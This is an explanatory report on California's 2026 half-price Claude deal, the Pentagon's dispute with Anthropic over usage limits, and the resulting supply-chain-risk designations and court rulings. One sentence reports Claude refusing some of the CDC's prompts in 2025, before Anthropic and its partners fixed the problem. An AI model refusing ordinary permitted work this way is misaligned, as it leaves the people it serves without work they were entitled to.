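# California's June 2026 deal for Claude and the federal supply-chain-risk label on Anthropic

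## The parties, the events and how governments buy AI

On June 29, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that California's state agencies, cities and counties could buy Claude at half price. Claude is an AI assistant made by Anthropic, a San Francisco company. In March, the US Department of Defense had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that buying from a company endangers government systems. The department applied the label after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude. Quartz reported that the label had existed for years but that the government had never before applied it to an American company.

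California was offering its whole workforce Claude, which the Pentagon had begun removing from its own systems. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* said the deal came at "a politically charged moment".

By the time of California's June 2026 deal, Anthropic had received two supply-chain-risk designations under different federal laws. A federal judge in California had blocked one in March, while a federal appeals court in Washington had left the other in force. The judge held the blocked designation unlawful in August, and the appeals court upheld the other in September. Both laws govern federal purchasing. The legal question behind the California deal is whether a designation under these laws can apply to what a state buys for itself.

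### The parties

Much of what follows about Anthropic comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Neither side disputes the facts it sets out, with a few marked exceptions. Anthropic develops AI and works on AI safety and policy, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argues for AI safety. Claude is a large language model, a program that uses patterns learned from enormous amounts of data to write, answer questions and act. It can summarize a report, for example, and with access to other software tools it can carry out a task without a person directing each step. US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.

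"The Pentagon" is the common name for the Department of Defense. Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, the name used in the court papers. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, made both supply-chain-risk designations. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump separately ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

The parties on the California side are Newsom, a Democrat who has been governor since 2019, and the California Department of Technology (CDT), which runs technology purchasing and services for the whole state government. CDT's director, Chris Given, is also the state's chief information officer.

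Each party has a stake in how these events are described. Anthropic is selling a product and suing the federal government, the Pentagon is defending its decision in court, and the governor's office is promoting an agreement it made.

### How a government buys AI

Governments buy software through contracts, as companies do, but public bodies must usually also follow written rules on competition and security. The contract sets the price, the length of the deal and what the vendor must provide. AI assistants are usually sold through per-seat licenses, under which the buyer pays for each employee who gets an account, so a department that wants Claude for 200 analysts pays for 200 seats. *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) describes a 50 percent discount on the price per seat.

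Buyers can also pay by volume for access to an API, an interface that lets other programs send text to the model and receive answers. Companies that build Claude into their own products tend to buy it this way, and some of them are defense contractors. A government can therefore use Claude without having a contract with Anthropic. For example, it may have bought a data-analysis system from a prime contractor (the company that signs with the government) that has Anthropic as a subcontractor. The Pentagon got Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms. An agency that wants to stop using a supplier therefore has to check other companies' products as well as its own contracts.

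The customer agrees to a price and to the vendor's usage policy, which lists things the customer promises not to do with the product. Anthropic's policy rules out what the company calls "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". The list varies by customer. As of January 2026, the Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two limits the Pentagon wanted removed.

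Anthropic's technical ability to enforce its usage policy depends on the version of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that cannot change what the model does, and Anthropic cannot see the risk scores it records. For the Pentagon, the policy was therefore purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not directly see how the military was using the model. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version in 2025 when Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

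Security checks usually come first. The federal government vets cloud services through a program called FedRAMP. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, cleared Claude at FedRAMP's "High" level and at the Pentagon's own Impact Levels 4 and 5. Together these are the highest cloud certifications for unclassified information. For classified work, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance.

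The United States has no single government buyer. Even the federal government buys through several agencies. The Pentagon's AI office signed its own agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, and GSA announced another in August to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government. States are even more independent, each with its own procurement law, budget and officials, and California doesn't need federal approval to buy office software with state money.

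The California Department of Technology (CDT) negotiates one agreement for the whole state, and departments then order from it through a new online portal, Statewide Information Technology Shared Services (SITeS). Tiffany Angulo, the CDT deputy director in charge of technology procurement, argues in the department's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) that this saves time and money and spares each department "a lengthy procurement process". Departments don't have to order anything. StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic’s AI tools at half price* describes the deal as a contract to provide access.

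States can also build their own AI tools. California workers designed an assistant called Poppy for common state tasks, and Newsday counted more than 20 departments and agencies developing or using it. Building and buying can overlap, since the state used Claude in developing Poppy.

### What supply-chain risk ordinarily means

In business, "supply-chain risk" covers almost any way a supplier can let a customer down, from a factory fire to a bankruptcy. Security officials use the term more narrowly, for the risk of deliberate tampering. A buyer of computer equipment or software depends on everyone who designed it, shipped it, installed it and now sends it updates. A hostile government that controls or can pressure one of those people might plant something harmful in the product before the buyer first switches it on, or add it in an update years later. The buyer's own defenses are little help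 because the buyer has already let the product into its systems.

Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow company that makes antivirus software, is a standard example. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian federal agencies to find Kaspersky's products on their systems and start removing them within 90 days. Antivirus software can read nearly every file on a machine and constantly receives updates from its maker. The department feared that the Russian government could exploit that access, with or without the company's help. Kaspersky denied any improper ties to that government. Congress wrote a ban on federal use into law that December. Neither measure stopped cities or households from buying the software at that time.

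The Kaspersky case was typical in that a foreign maker, subject to a rival government's power, had a technical route into the buyer's machines. According to Quartz, the laws behind Anthropic's two designations were designed with such foreign adversaries in mind. Anthropic is an American company whose quarrel with the Pentagon began over contract terms. One of the main disputes in court was whether Anthropic has any technical route into a copy of Claude that the military is running.

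### The court terms

On March 9, 2026, Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. It challenged one in the federal district court in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin took the case. It challenged the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges to that designation directly. The two cases followed different procedures, and several of the rulings were provisional.

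A preliminary injunction orders a party to stop doing something before the court has decided the case. The judge considers, among other things, whether the side requesting the order will probably win and whether it would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. Lin issued one against the government on March 26. CBS News, in *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*, called it an early win for Anthropic, and DW reported that Lin delayed its effect by seven days so that the government could appeal. The injunction restored the situation as it stood on February 27, before the President and Hegseth acted. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still switch to other AI suppliers by lawful means.

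Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, which would have suspended the second designation until the judges decided the case. The judges refused in an order of April 8, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy published their reasoning in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The refusal kept the designation in force but did not settle whether it was lawful, and the judges agreed to hear the case quickly. The government appealed Lin's injunction in April, and at both sides' request that appeal was put on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

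Summary judgment is a final decision without a trial. A judge can grant it when the two sides have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters, which leaves only the law to decide. A dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could find for the side opposing the request on the evidence. On August 27 Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. Lin ruled for the government on one constitutional claim, and also for certain agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps. The March injunction had rested on a forecast of who would win, whereas the August ruling was a final decision, though the losing side may still appeal.

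A panel of three appeals court judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, heard Anthropic's case and ruled against the company on September 25 by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the result as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

A side that loses before a panel can ask for rehearing en banc, by all of the court's active judges. Courts grant few such requests. In the D.C. Circuit, a majority of the eligible judges must vote for rehearing, as they did in June 2026 in *In re: Donald J. Trump*, an unrelated case in which the order lists eleven judges. A vote to rehear ordinarily cancels the panel's judgment, so it would help Anthropic even before the full court heard argument.

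Anthropic filed its request on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but they show that a panel's ruling can be reversed.

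### The main dates

The dates of the federal dispute come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. |
| Fall 2025 | The Pentagon tells Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. |
| February 27, 2026 | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces the supply-chain-risk label. |
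| March 3, 2026 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. |
| March 9, 2026 | Anthropic files cases in San Francisco and Washington. |
| March 26, 2026 | Judge Lin issues a preliminary injunction against the government. |
| March 30, 2026 | Newsom signs an executive order on how California buys and uses AI. |
| April 8, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to stay the second designation. |
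| June 29, 2026 | Newsom announces the half-price deal for Claude. |
| August 27, 2026 | Lin grants Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. |
| September 25, 2026 | A D.C. Circuit panel upholds the second designation, 2–1. |
| October 13, 2026 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. |
| November 20, 2026 | The request is still pending, as Morse reports. |

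## The contract dispute that led to the label

### How the military came to use Claude

The Pentagon got Claude mainly through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor whose software military and intelligence offices already used. In November 2024 Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business announced that they would offer Claude to those offices on a system cleared for secret information. Ordinary Claude may refuse to work with classified material, so Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle it, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit.

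The July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, was meant to spread AI across the department. By February 2026 Claude was "the only AI model operating inside classified defense systems", according to Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic*. Analysts and planners used it for intelligence analysis, simulations, operational planning and cyber operations. Semafor reported that the military had used it in recent operations in Venezuela and Iran, and quoted an analyst who expected its removal to be "painful". The Pentagon was trying to change the terms for using Claude, which it could not quickly replace.

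### The two usage limits

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons cover.

The surveillance limit covered people in the United States and left the military free to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. In Amodei's example of a forbidden use, the government buys records of where Americans go, what they read online and whom they associate with, which it can already do without a warrant. Each record reveals little alone, but a capable model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, for millions of people at once. Amodei conceded that some of this may be legal today, so the limit was stricter than the law. The statement does not specify how many people must be monitored for surveillance to count as "mass".

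The weapons limit applied to systems that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and select and attack targets on their own. It did not cover partially autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine, which Amodei called vital to the defense of democracy. A drone that steers itself toward a target chosen by a soldier would presumably be allowed. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make AI reliable enough for them, an offer the Pentagon had not accepted.

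Anthropic says the Pentagon did not object to either limit when it began using Claude Gov. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no military operation the limits had obstructed.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon's position changed in September 2025, while the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give commercial AI models to the department's three million civilian and military staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause that let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic had never supplied a model without a usage policy. It agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions.

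From December 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated by email and traded drafts of contract language. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these private talks as consistently respectful. In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the military's expertise. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

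On January 9, Hegseth had signed a six-page AI strategy memorandum that made the Pentagon's bargaining position a rule for every AI vendor (Department of War, 2026). It told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave them 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The same paragraph rejected "social ideology" in AI models. Elsewhere, the memorandum argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making a model follow human intentions.

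Defense One (2026) explained that, in practice, a military use of AI would need to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general. After January 9, Michael had much less room to compromise, because exempting Anthropic would have required an exception to the secretary's written order.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argued that the law, not a vendor, should limit military operations. Congress writes the law, courts apply it, and voters can remove the people in charge, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Contract terms also need interpreting, and a company and a general might disagree during an operation about whether a system counts as fully autonomous.

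Michael worried about this partly because of a meeting on December 4. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department there that it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. That is a bad arrangement for an officer with minutes to act. Michael also cited a conversation with a software vendor in which an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record does not show what the executive's concern was, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that Anthropic had no objection to that use. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) denied seeking any part in operational decisions and described the limits as covering "high-level usage areas". Still, a customer could reasonably dislike depending on a supplier that reserves even two exceptions. Lawfare,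 which criticized the government's response, accepted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's side.

The Pentagon added that it had no wish to do what the limits forbade. OpenAI, which was negotiating with it at the time, got the same impression about surveillance: the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning any. This helps both sides' arguments, because if the Pentagon never intended these uses, the limits would have barely constrained it, and Anthropic would have lost little by dropping them. The remaining disagreement was over who had the authority to decide, which is harder to compromise on than a list of uses.

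Anthropic made two arguments, which are not equally strong against the Pentagon's. One was about reliability. Language models make mistakes that their makers cannot fully predict, and an error in a weapon that picks its own targets could kill civilians or American troops. A manufacturer is well placed to say what its product cannot safely do. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, called the limits "reasonable" and wrote that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, Associated Press). The Pentagon could answer that it tests weapons itself before fielding them and does not need a vendor's permission to decide that they work.

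The surveillance argument is more open to objection. Amodei claimed that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with purchased data. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But if the law has a gap, the usual remedy is for Congress to close it, and until then Anthropic was asking the government to accept a private company's rule in place of the public one. A company may still decline to sell a service it thinks harmful, and Anthropic said throughout that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. Ending the contract would have satisfied both principles.

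Federal policy later moved a little toward addressing Anthropic's concern. A June 6 memorandum banned the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Because the ban depends on what the law forbids, on its face it would not stop the lawful use of purchased data that worried Amodei.

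### The last week of February

By February both sides were arguing in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and on February 12 he gave the New York Times an interview on the same subject. Hegseth had said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Anthropic met in Washington on Tuesday, February 24. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on an account of the meeting by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute. By her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not call Claude unsafe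 or insecure. The meeting ended with an ultimatum that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on Friday. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and military partners. Hegseth might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to supply goods it considers essential to national defense.

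The two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Claude as too dangerous to buy and the other treated it as essential. Amodei made this point on Thursday, February 26, when he publicly refused the request, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to it. By then the Pentagon had sent new wording that it presented as a compromise. O'Brien and Toropin reported that Anthropic rejected that too, saying it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The company promised a smooth handover if the Pentagon chose another supplier.

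At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted the government-wide ban on his social network, Truth Social. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Anthropic's technology would get six months to phase it out. In the post, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label on X, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The plan no longer included using the Defense Production Act.

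O'Brien and Toropin noted that Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon contract. The label was a larger threat because it could drive away the many other companies that sell to the military. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked whether "careful analysis or political considerations" had driven the decision. Elon Musk, whose competing chatbot Grok the Pentagon planned to admit to classified networks, sided with the administration.

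### OpenAI's agreement

That same Friday OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement to supply AI for classified work. Earlier that day its chief executive, Sam Altman, had defended Anthropic on television and suggested that most of the industry shared the same red lines. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on Saturday and expanded on Monday, March 2, quotes parts of the contract. The contract includes the wording Anthropic had refused and adds conditions.

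| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Use within Anthropic's policy | "All lawful purposes", subject to safety and oversight protocols |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even where the law allows it | No intentional domestic surveillance, including through purchased personal data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
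| Company's technical control once the model is in use | None | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards; its security-cleared engineers assist |

The wording on purchased data was added only on March 2, and it covers the practice Amodei had complained about. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. OpenAI's surveillance terms were therefore close to what Anthropic had wanted, although the word "intentionally" does not rule out accidental surveillance and the reference to existing law is open to dispute.

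OpenAI got weaker terms on weapons. Its clause applies only where law or the Pentagon's own policy already requires human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. However, the published extracts give a version date only for the directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because the weapon would have to carry the model on board. That is a practical obstacle, and it holds only as long as no one builds a weapon that takes instructions over a network.

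OpenAI claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It had an interest in making that comparison, having just won business that Anthropic was losing, but the technical part of the claim has some force because OpenAI kept its own filters running and could update them. The Pentagon thus objected to Anthropic, which had two contractual limits and no means of enforcing them, but accepted OpenAI, which had considerable day-to-day technical control. The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon cared most about the general rule that lawful uses were allowed. OpenAI had conceded that rule and built its protections around it, whereas Anthropic wanted two exceptions. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a commentary by thezvi that is sympathetic to Anthropic, calls the demand for all lawful use "highly unusual language".

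OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply-chain risk and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

### The political background and the final talks

The dispute was already partly political before February 27, and the courts later weighed this when they considered whether the label was retaliation. Anthropic had supported state and federal AI legislation. In his post, Hegseth linked the company to "Silicon Valley ideology" and to "effective altruism", a philanthropic movement with long ties to AI safety work. In a message to staff on the evening of the announcements, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for backing AI regulation and for holding to its red lines. He also called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". The message leaked on March 4, and Amodei apologized for its tone the next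 day. In its April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, the D.C. Circuit named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation.

Negotiations continued after these events. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language, writing "I think we are very close here" and adding that he was running out of time. Later that day, Anthropic received Hegseth's formal notice, dated March 3.

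## What the federal designations prohibit, and for whom

Anthropic received two designations on March 4. One is based on Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which concerns the Pentagon's national security systems. The other is based on Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Trump and Hegseth had already acted against Anthropic in posts on February 27.

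The four acts applied to different buyers, though news reports often merge them into one ban. When Newsom announced California's deal on June 29, Judge Lin's injunction was blocking three of the acts, and only the Section 4713 designation was in force.

| | Presidential directive | Hegseth's post | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 27 | February 27 | March 3, received March 4 | March 3, received March 4 |
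| Law cited | None | None | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Findings required | No statute invoked, so none specified | No statute invoked, so none specified | Exclusion is necessary for national security; milder measures are not reasonably available | The same two, after two senior officials jointly report a significant risk |
| Notice to the company | None given | None given, apart from the ultimatum of February 24 | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and 30 days to reply, which the agency can postpone in an urgent case |
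| What it bars | Federal agencies from using Anthropic's products | Military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Anthropic from supplying national security systems at the Pentagon | Anthropic from supplying information technology to the Pentagon, directly or through contractors |
| Where Anthropic could challenge it | Federal district court | Federal district court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

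### The two posts of February 27

Trump's order covered future purchases as well as current use, since he wrote that the government would "not do business with them again". A briefing for contractors by the law firm Venable, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, describes two established ways to bar a company from all federal work, neither of which Trump's post mentioned. An agency can suspend or debar a contractor, a process that normally gives the company notice and a chance to respond. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which has members from several agencies, can also recommend an order that excludes a supplier or removes its products from government systems.

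In the post announcing the supply-chain-risk label, Hegseth also declared that, effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". That went much further than either designation. Under it, a company that sold boots to the Army could not have used Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering emails from civilian customers.

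Read literally, the post applied even to Anthropic's main corporate shareholders, Google and Amazon's cloud business, because both work with the military. Anthropic listed them in its court filing as the only publicly held companies that own 10 percent or more of its stock.

An earlier ban of this kind, the "Huawei ban" in a defense law for the 2019 fiscal year, prohibits federal contractors from using certain telecommunications equipment even in their private operations. Venable pointed out that Congress had explicitly authorized that restriction, and found no comparable legal support for Hegseth's. Anthropic argued at the time that a Section 3252 designation could cover only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. Lin later ruled that Hegseth had exceeded his statutory authority by extending the ban to contractors' other business.

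### How a Section 3252 designation works

Congress passed the law behind Section 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a globalized technology industry had left Pentagon networks open to attack. Only the secretary of defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can use it. It covers national security systems, which include those used for intelligence work, commanding forces and operating weapons. An ordinary office program would usually fall outside it.

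A secretary who invokes the law can reject a bidder that fails the supply-chain standards for a purchase, or one that scores badly when supply-chain risk is part of the evaluation. The secretary can also direct a contractor to exclude a particular subcontractor. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* limits all these powers to a "covered procurement", which is roughly a purchase whose specifications, scoring rules or contract clauses already deal with supply-chain risk. The designation therefore takes effect through particular contracts and requires nothing of a company with no role in them.

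Before acting, the secretary must consult procurement officials and put the two findings in writing. The secretary must also notify congressional committees, explaining which milder measures the department considered and why they were inadequate. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

The statute gives the company no right to advance notice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suggested this was because Congress was presumably thinking of foreign adversaries, who have no constitutional right to due process. Anthropic has that right, and Lin later ruled that the government had violated it. Hegseth's letter took effect immediately and gave the company 30 days to appeal.

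The government's lawyers told Lin that the designation kept Anthropic out of "procurements involving national security systems", as a contractor or a subcontractor. In those procurements, the regulations cover equipment that the contract requires the contractor to use, or whose use is significant to the work. They exclude equipment acquired "incidental to a contract", which would presumably include a missile maker's payroll software.

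### How a Section 4713 designation works

Section 4713 is available to more agencies and covers more technology than Section 3252. The head of any executive agency can invoke it, and it applies to "covered articles", which include information technology, cloud services, telecommunications equipment and devices with computing built in. A writing assistant for a Pentagon personnel office would normally be covered by Section 4713 but not by Section 3252. Like Section 3252, it applies only to purchases that already involve supply-chain risk in some formal way. Unlike Section 3252, it also lets an agency declare that a company is not a "responsible source", a status that suppliers need to win federal contracts.

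The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must first jointly recommend action. The agency then notifies the company and, as far as security allows, shares the information behind the recommendation. The company has 30 days to reply. The agency head, in consultation with the agency's chief information security officer, may make the written determination only after considering the reply. Congress must again receive an explanation.

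An agency head who invokes the exception for "an urgent national security interest" can postpone the notice and decide before hearing from the company. The agency must still give the notice and review the company's reply "as soon as practicable" afterward, and may have to modify its decision in response.

Hegseth relied on this exception. By Anthropic's account, the notice it received on March 4 gave no facts and did not mention urgency. The company first saw the recommendation, the risk analysis and Hegseth's written determination on March 19, the day the government's reply in the D.C. Circuit was due. In the determination, Hegseth asserted urgency in one sentence that closely followed the statute's wording. He also took every procurement action the law allows against all of Anthropic's covered products.

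The *SECURE Technology Act* (2018), which contains Section 4713, gives the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges to designations under that section and gives companies 60 days to file. Section 3252 has no such provision. Lin could therefore block the Section 3252 designation but had no power over the Section 4713 one, although both rested on the same dispute and the same four-page risk memorandum.

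The designation binds the Pentagon and its supply chain. To impose a similar restriction, a civilian agency would need its own determination under Section 4713 or an order following a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council. Anthropic warned the D.C. Circuit that Hegseth's designation could trigger the council's process, because the Pentagon has a seat on the council. The Pentagon must review the designation every year, so the first review is due by March 2027.

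### "An adversary" and "any person"

Sections 3252 and 4713 define supply-chain risk in similar but not identical terms. The wording below comes from the U.S. Code, with Section 4713 taken from *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*.

| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
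| What they might do it to | A national security system | Information technology and related products and services |
| When | From design to maintenance | From design to "disposition, or retirement" |
| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it |

The first row matters most for Anthropic. To use Section 3252, the Pentagon has to identify a risk from an adversary, and it is hard to call an American company with a Top Secret clearance an adversary. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the earlier version of the law described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 has no such requirement. It covers risks from "any person", a term that in federal law ordinarily includes companies, including American ones.

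Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit described Section 4713 as addressing the risk that "adversaries" will commit sabotage, but the definition doesn't use that word. The law's history gives Anthropic's reading more support. A 2018 Senate committee report described the threat as "hostile nation states and other bad actors" and cited Kaspersky and the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE as examples. But Congress chose a wider term than "adversaries", and it also barred agencies from excluding an otherwise qualified supplier solely because of foreign ownership. Both choices suggest that Congress cared more about what a supplier might do than about where it came from.

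Section 4713 applies only if there is a risk that someone will interfere with a product to spy on, disrupt or manipulate its use. One of the main questions before the D.C. Circuit was whether a supplier's openly stated contract terms can amount to such a risk.

### The removal order

The Pentagon's chief information officer implemented the designations through a memorandum to the department's leaders, dated March 6 according to Anthropic's brief and March 5 according to the district court's order. Every part of the department had to stop using Anthropic's products and remove them from "all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days, which ended at the start of September. Officials also had to take the company off approved product and vendor lists.

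The order also applied to defense contractors. Contracting officers had to write the restriction "into all current and future contracts", and contractors had the same 180 days to comply. Anthropic says the Pentagon also canceled the agreement worth up to $200 million.

The memorandum covered all the department's systems, which is more than Section 3252 allows, so only Section 4713 could support its full scope. That helps explain why the removal continued after Lin blocked the Section 3252 designation in March. In April, after the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation, MeriTalk reported that contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

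Over the summer, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems for Anthropic's products and remove them by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), which drew on an internal memo obtained by the trade publication Breaking Defense.

Identifying the products was difficult. A contractor might have Claude built into software that it sells to the Pentagon, or its programmers might have used Claude to write some of the code. Removing the model is a clear task in the first case, but in the second the software contains no model to remove. Trade associations told Lin that their members had "no clear guidance" on work of this kind.

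### What the civilian agencies did

Civilian agencies began acting within hours of Trump's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day, and the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that the agency was ending all use of Claude. On Saturday, February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize a Claude model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reposted Trump's order on Monday, and by the end of the week Anthropic's models were gone from the department's systems.

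The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access "until further guidance", while leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, paused work it funded that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. State Department staff received an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP and strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

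Records quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suggest that these agencies acted on the President's direction rather than on their own findings under Section 4713, which each could have tried to make. In its message, the State Department gave the reason as "[p]er POTUS", and Bessent wrote that Treasury was acting "[a]t the direction of @POTUS".

The General Services Administration's (GSA) decision mattered more than any other single agency's because other agencies buy through it. On the evening of February 27, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi.gov, where agencies could use several companies' AI models, and from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts for commercial products. GSA's August 2025 agreement with Anthropic had offered Claude at $1 per agency, but agencies now had no ordinary way to order it through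 GSA. Congress and the federal courts, which do not answer to the President, would have lost the same route.

After Lin's injunction, agencies could no longer cite Trump's order as a reason to refuse Claude. But the injunction did not require any agency to resume buying it, and an agency that had spent March moving its staff to another product had little reason to move them back.

### Four users

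Suppose a company writes radar software for Navy ships and scheduling software for airlines, and its programmers use Claude for both. A Pentagon personnel office uses Claude to draft job descriptions, and the Treasury uses it to summarize public comments on new rules. The table shows which federal acts barred each use at three points in 2026.

| User | Mid-March | June 29 | Since September 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
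| Pentagon personnel office | Presidential directive; Section 4713 designation | Section 4713 designation | Section 4713 designation |
| Company, on Navy work | Hegseth's post; both designations | Section 4713 designation | Section 4713 designation |
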